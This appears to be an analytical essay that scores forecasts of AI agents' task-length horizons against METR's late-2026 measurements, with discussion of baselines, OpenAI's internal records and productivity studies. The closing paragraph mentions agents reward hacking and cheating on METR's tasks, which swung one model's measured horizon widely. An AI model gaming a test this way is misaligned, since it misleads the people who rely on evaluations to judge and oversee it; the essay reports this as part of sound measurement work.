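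The evaluation task resembles a senior engineer's work more than it may seem to, because both require deciding what is worth building, anticipating how it could go wrong, and producing something colleagues will want to use. An agent can't keep trying designs until one passes a test, because the only test is a colleague's opinion.

Agents are improving at this too. METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year ago. Clearing that bar evidently doesn't make a model useful to METR. A step from one verbal grade to another can't be converted into a doubling time, so these ratings don't show whether judgement is improving as quickly as coding. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like evaluation design to remain hard to establish.

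AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a harder trial. The researchers behind two unpublished papers wrote down their main research questions, and frontier agents then had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The same researchers reviewed the agents' papers and clearly rejected both.

The team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. They could see how much time and model budget remained and had instructions to use it, but both finished hours before the deadline with more than half of the budget unspent. Their own AI reviewers had pointed out many of the problems that the experts later raised, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats.

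Employers would see most of these failures in a weak new hire, and few are specific to research. But the trial covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work. The original research also took months, so the agents failed at something larger than a week's work. A fairer trial for this forecast would give an agent an open-ended engineering job that takes a person five days, and the reviewer wouldn't know whether a person or an AI had done it.

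### The people behind the task lengths

Witkin's other main criticism is of METR's human baselines. For HCAST, 140 people made 563 attempts, and METR found most of these people through its employees' professional networks. Witkin considers it unscientific to generalise from them to software engineers as a whole.

He is right if the claim is that a typical engineer needs 40 hours for a given task. METR claims only to measure how long skilled people with little context take, and the hours mainly serve to rank tasks by difficulty. The sample only has to order the tasks roughly correctly to do that, and agents do succeed less often as the listed times rise. But it is still uncertain what "40 hours" means.

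Witkin also finds it bizarre to pay people by the hour when measuring how long they take. The contractors earned $50 to $100 an hour, so they earned more by working slowly. But METR also paid a bonus for success, equal to half the hourly rate times the average completion time, and another for being the fastest, equal to the full rate times that average.

On a task that takes four hours on average, a contractor paid $100 an hour who finishes first in three hours earns $300 in wages, $200 for success and $400 for speed, or $900 in total. One who finishes in five hours, behind someone else, earns $700. Contractors who might be the fastest therefore had a strong reason to hurry, while those who expected to lose could earn another $100 by taking an extra hour. The times are probably somewhat inflated, but even if every task length were doubled, agents would need only one more doubling to make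 up for it, which would take less than four months at the latest pace.

Witkin concludes that METR's benchmark tells us "almost nothing" about whether AI will replace many knowledge workers. OpenAI's records are evidence against the broadest version of that claim. They don't use METR's tasks or its contractors, yet they also show improvement, with success on day-long tasks rising from 13% to 35% in seven months. Even if easier requests caused part of that increase, the gains on METR's suite coincided with gains on work that people wanted done. But the records support Witkin's doubts about using the benchmark to judge how often agents succeed in ordinary work, since nobody could have guessed from METR's chart that agents would still fail on most two-to-four-hour requests.

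### Is more finished work coming out?

If agents could do a large part of an engineer's week, companies should be finishing more work. OpenAI reports that its researchers contribute code faster, and that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. Its computing capacity has also grown considerably since 2025, so these gains can't all be attributed to agents. Some smaller changes are easier to attribute to agents. Attendance fell at the office hours that several teams held to help colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

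In an internal poll at OpenAI, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the latest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024, according to Infobae. This doesn't show that the model can do the engineer's job from start to finish, because agents have other advantages. They answer immediately, work at night and can run in several copies, and two-thirds of the researchers ran four or more at once at peak times. A researcher might reasonably prefer four unreliable agents that can each do an hour's work to one engineer who can do a week's.

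The same researchers complained that agents lack "research taste" and produce sloppy work that needs close review. They attributed all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra to people. Some of those who worked on the first stage of GPT-6.2 Astra's training had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and one credited Codex with key insights. TechRadar also reports that testing experimental tools now takes one day instead of several, but that seemingly finished tasks can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to correct.

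In ordinary work, much of the extra coding done with AI has not led to more products. *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads. At the top of that range, developers do more than twice as much coding per release. Some releases may have become larger, so counting them could miss part of the gain. But a release also requires someone to choose the features, review the changes and take responsibility for the result, and faster coding only leaves more time for that work.

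## Which forecasts came closest, and why?

Forecasts that extended the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 came closest to METR's reported result of about a work week. Those based on the full trend since 2019 put a one-week horizon in 2028, while the scenario *AI 2027* had agents doing months of work by late 2026. The ranking is different for ordinary engineering work, because some people who misjudged the trend predicted quite accurately how little it would affect that work.

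Forecast errors are easier to compare in doublings than in hours. If the true horizon is 40 hours, a forecast of 20 is one doubling too low and a forecast of 80 is one doubling too high. METR's estimate for GPT-6 Astra could be wrong by about a doubling either way, so forecast errors smaller than that are weak evidence about who forecast well.

The earliest of these forecasts date from March 2025, when METR published its trend and Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, wrote about what would follow if it continued. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives her forecast of 14 January and the much higher one that replaced it on 5 March. An informal poll of METR's staff, probably from around the end of 2025, had 12 answers to one question and 10 to another. A Forecasting Research Institute panel gave its estimate in spring 2026.

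The results in the table assume that GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and an 80% horizon of about 8 hours. They are based on METR's suite unless the table names another kind of task.

| Forecast | Measure | Prediction | Main reason | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, March 2025 | 50% horizon | one month in mid-2029, so a week in spring 2028 | trend since 2019 | about a year and a half too late |
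| Kwa and colleagues' faster alternative, March 2025 | 50% horizon | one month in 2027, perhaps late 2026, and a week some months earlier | trend of 2024 and 2025 | about right |
| Todd, March 2025 | 50% horizon | several weeks by late 2028 | trend since 2019 | probably well over a year too late |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 80% horizon | months by late 2026 | doublings that get shorter | more than five doublings too high |
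| METR staff, about the end of 2025 | 50% horizon | 68% chance of over 16 hours, 29% of over 32 | not given | both apparently happened |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 50% horizon | 24 hours | trend since 2019, raised slightly | 0.7 doublings too low |
| *METR Time Horizons*, early 2026 | doubling time | back to seven months in 2026 or 2027 | gains from reinforcement learning run out | no sign of it yet |
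| Cotra, March 2026 | 50% horizon | over 100 hours | Claude Opus 4.6 and large finished projects | at least 1.3 doublings too high |
| Greenblatt, on evidence to March 2026 | 50% horizon on easily checked software tasks | years to decades | agents can test their own work | nobody has measured it |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, spring 2026 | 80% horizon | about 3.4 hours | not given | more than one doubling too low |

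### The choice of trend

In METR's 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues preferred to forecast from the long trend, a sensible statistical choice with so few recent models. That forecast turned out to be poor, but the paper also included a good forecast based on the faster trend.

Todd also used the long trend, though he noted that progress had been faster in the past year. He thought the trend would more likely than not continue until 2028, because investment in computing power and research would keep growing until then. At METR's latest pace, the best agents should reach a two-week horizon around the end of 2026, nearly two years before the date he forecast.

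But he was too optimistic about reliability. He expected agents that could do half of all multi-week tasks to do close to 100% of multi-day tasks. On a METR curve where the 50% horizon is five times the 80% horizon, an agent with a 50% horizon of three weeks would still fail about 15% of two-day tasks.

Cotra's January forecast shows how much a forecast depends on the years used to estimate the trend. She started from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate they would reach somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised this to 24 hours in case the recent trend was faster, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours.

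With the data METR had in mid-January, a five-hour horizon would grow to about 19 hours on the trend since 2019, 27 hours on the trend since 2023 and 65 hours on the trend since 2024. Cotra could therefore have used the trend since 2023 and still ended up close to 24 hours. Two weeks later, METR released a larger suite, TH1.1, which raised the 27-hour figure to 42 hours. Her range also holds up fairly well, since she gave a one-in-five chance to a horizon above 40 hours, and a result near 40 is therefore not very surprising.

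Forecasts based on a very short window of data could instead be too low. One forum commenter extended the trend between two 2025 OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and predicted an 8-hour horizon in September 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already 12 hours in February of that year.

### Scoring METR's own staff

The staff poll implies a median of roughly 22 hours and about a 20% chance that the horizon would exceed 40 hours. Cotra's January forecast was almost the same, partly because she had joined METR and knew the same data.

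The Brier score, a common way to score probabilities, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. The staff score 0.10 on the 16-hour question and, if the horizon is 40 hours, 0.50 on the 32-hour question. Their average would then be 0.30, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to both questions.

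But if GPT-6 Astra's true horizon is 30 hours and no other model has passed 32 hours, the second score drops to 0.08 and the average to 0.09, which is very good. METR's measurements can't reliably distinguish 30 hours from 40, so two questions and one uncertain measurement are not enough to tell whether METR's staff are good forecasters.

### Why Cotra changed her mind

By March, Cotra thought her January forecast was much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, more than twice that of the earlier model. She didn't take that estimate literally, and she also looked at the individual results. METR's suite had 19 software engineering tasks with estimated lengths above eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Agents had also built a C compiler and a browser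 and ported a large game. She found it implausible that, after ten more months of such progress, agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks.

Cotra's new guess was a horizon of over 100 hours by the end of the year on tasks like METR's, if anyone could measure it. Simple extrapolation gives about the same figure, since 12 hours in early February becomes roughly 100 by the end of December if the horizon doubles every three and a half months. The 12-hour estimate is the weak point, because one of the adjustments in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), published two weeks after her post, lowers it to 7 hours 38 minutes. At the same pace, that lower estimate would grow to about 65 hours by the end of December.

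Cotra also had a theoretical reason to expect longer horizons. Several people can't usefully split up the work of debugging one failing test, because each step depends on the last. A day's work is somewhat easier to divide, though the parts keep affecting one another. A month-long project usually splits into pieces that people can work on in parallel. If most long projects are really collections of tasks lasting a few weeks, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks could complete projects of almost any size, with some agents managing and others doing the individual tasks.

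She doubted that this would fully work, because someone has to divide up the project, and doing that cleanly for six months of work might itself take two months. But she thought it might work for a surprisingly large class of software, since agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than people do.

A colleague of hers had therefore suggested measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. According to the post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, team time and solo time had been very similar in METR's suite so far because its tasks were short. If team time is the better measure of difficulty for agents, horizons measured in solo time should start to grow faster than exponentially at around the length where work becomes easy to divide. METR's reported doubling time of 3.6 months doesn't show an obvious shift to faster-than-exponential growth, but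 the shift could still come once horizons pass a week or two.

It isn't clear that the revision improved her forecast. If the best horizon at the end of the year is 40 hours, her January forecast of 24 hours was closer than her March forecast of 100. But if the newest models have already reached the nearly 70 hours that METR's reported trend implies for late November, the March forecast is closer, because it is half a doubling too high and the January forecast is one and a half doublings too low.

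### The path in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* charted a faster-than-exponential line that put the 80% horizon at 4 hours at the end of 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 27 minutes, about three doublings less. A commenter on tdo's post had predicted this shortfall in August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 25 minutes and an eightfold improvement by December seemed out of reach. Another commenter noted that the scenario required a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, by the end of August, but the best model was at 75%.

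The gap then grew. Naam says the chart predicts tasks of several months by now and more than a year by the end of 2027. Two work months would be about 40 times the 8 hours that GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon suggests.

That line became famous and was one of the worst horizon forecasts, but it was only one possible path. The model that Lifland and Jurkovic built for the same scenario produced one of the best. If the doubling time stays at 4.5 months, a case Lifland gave a 45% chance, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 minutes grow to 7.6 hours by the end of 2026. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, they grow to about 22 hours. Both figures leave out the speed-up from AI research assistance. GPT-6 Astra's 8 hours are almost exactly on the constant path, and a 70-hour model would have an 80% horizon of about 14 hours, between the two.

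Soon after publication, in May 2025, Lifland moved his horizon model's median date for a superhuman coder from 2027 to 2029. By the project's definition, a superhuman coder matches a company's best engineer at any coding task while being much faster and cheaper.

### Expecting progress to slow

*METR Time Horizons*, published just after TH1.1, treated the fast trend as temporary. Its chart included a path that returned to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026, and its author expected to learn during the year whether the fast pace could last.

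By May the evidence was already against an early slowdown. If the best model's horizon had doubled every seven months, starting from Claude Opus 4.5's at its release, it would have been about 9 hours when METR reported at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. By early September it would have been about 13 hours, a third of the figure reported for GPT-6 Astra. That error is larger than the usual margin of a factor of two. The post also allowed for a slowdown in 2027, which nobody can check yet.

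The Forecasting Research Institute panel's median forecast, an 80% horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of the year, implied a slowdown. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about 1 hour 10 minutes. Growing from there to 3.4 hours takes one doubling every seven months, which is METR's long-run pace, though the panel may not have reasoned that way. Claude Mythos Preview had already reached 3 hours 6 minutes by May, so the median allowed for hardly any progress in the remaining seven months.

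### Greenblatt's changing expectations

Greenblatt follows the field closely, and his published forecasts have still been wrong in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he recalls having seen fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an 8-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. He calculated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 for 2024 and 210 over the longer run, and concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before.

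Claude Opus 4.6 reached the 8-hour horizon about six months later. By then he had been expecting slightly slower progress in 2026 than in 2025, but in his post for Redwood Research he predicted that 2026 would be a good deal faster. He also admitted a larger mistake about easily checked tasks, where he had expected agents' horizons to be about 4 times as long as on METR's suite and now thought they were around 20 times as long.

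He forecast that at the end of 2026 agents would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on such tasks, if the tasks need few new ideas, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. The two horizons would be this far apart if success rates fell very slowly as tasks got longer. An agent that can keep testing and repairing its work may eventually finish a huge project, yet still fail one short task in ten because of a small misunderstanding.

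If the factor of 20 still holds and GPT-6 Astra's horizon on METR's suite is 40 hours, its horizon on easily checked tasks would be 800 hours, or just under five work months. Reaching even one year would take a factor of 50. Greenblatt considered a factor well above 100 plausible, so the forecast could be right, but the published projects don't come close to showing it. If the budget for an attempt matches a person's pay at $150 an hour, one attempt at a one-year task could cost about $300,000. Estimating a horizon takes many attempts at many tasks, so nobody is likely to score this forecast properly.

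### Being right about the trend but wrong about the work

Lifland and Jurkovic agreed on how fast horizons were growing but disagreed about how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland thought it would need ten years on METR's scale, while Jurkovic put it at a month and a half. Their estimates differ by a factor of 80, much more than any two trend lines differ after two years.

Lifland's figure was high partly because he doubted that METR's tasks represented real work. He thought six months would be enough on real work, as timed with the best people under strong incentives, so he was discounting METR's hours by a factor of 20. METR's 40-hour figure for GPT-6 Astra is about 18 times the 50% horizon that OpenAI's records imply for October. The two factors are close partly by luck, since his discount also covered reliability and applied to far longer tasks. But he had already allowed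 for a large gap 17 months before OpenAI published its first records.

The two forecasters' extrapolation had agents mastering RE-Bench, METR's set of research problems, in 2026. They also expected that those agents would need substantial supervision on real eight-hour tasks but would sometimes do hours-long tasks with little help. This matches OpenAI's data well, since agents completed 35% of tasks of four to eight hours on their own.

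Greenblatt, by contrast, thought in March that horizons on tasks inside AI companies were only two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. The 18-fold gap makes his estimate look clearly wrong, unless OpenAI's hours are based on insiders who work up to ten times as fast as METR's contractors. In that case, the remaining gap could be as small as about twofold, which would fit his estimate.

The sceptics did better on this question than on the trend. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus ridiculed a claim from spring 2025 that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest tasks longer than an hour. A year later, OpenAI's agents were completing 23% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks, so he was right to reject the claim. But he also argued that the whole graph rested on a flawed premise, and METR's later measurements followed its trend fairly well.

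Many forecasters also underestimated how useful agents with fairly short horizons would be to AI companies. *METR Time Horizons* guessed that six-month horizons, in early 2028, would probably be enough to double the pace of research inside the companies. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's research was already moving at 1.9 times its earlier pace in October 2026, when the best reported horizon was about a week. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz puts the result several months ahead of *AI 2027*, even though that scenario had horizons growing far too fast.

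Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, has since returned to his original date. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as expecting an "intelligence explosion" in 2027. METR's estimate for Anthropic supports that view much better than the horizon data do, though it doesn't show that agents can do a week of an engineer's work on their own.

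### Questions that nobody can settle

Some of these forecasts would be hard to score even with perfect measurements. "Multi-week" could mean two weeks or seven, a difference of nearly two doublings. "Over 100 hours" has no upper limit, so it would be correct whether the true horizon was 110 hours or 5,000. A median with a range, like the one Cotra gave in January, is better because it is easier to prove wrong.

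The other difficulty was that METR's suite ran out of hard tasks. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* had warned, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the newest model on the chart, that nobody could forecast benchmark scores for the AIs of 2027 because hard enough benchmarks didn't exist yet. METR's time scale was supposed to avoid this problem, since an hour means the same on any suite, but someone still has to write the week-long tasks and find out how long they take. In March, Cotra doubted that METR would manage this for the year's best models. She was about half right, since METR published a harder suite in November but most of its human times are estimates.

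A forecast for the end of 2026 therefore also depended on how METR would measure horizons by then. The staff poll only partly accounted for this, by making its question conditional on METR still reporting a similar measure. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours depending on how METR treated reward hacking, so a question with a 32-hour threshold needs a rule for runs where the agent cheated. It also needs rules for whether a result like "at least 16 hours" counts and for what happens if METR changes its task suite before the deadline.
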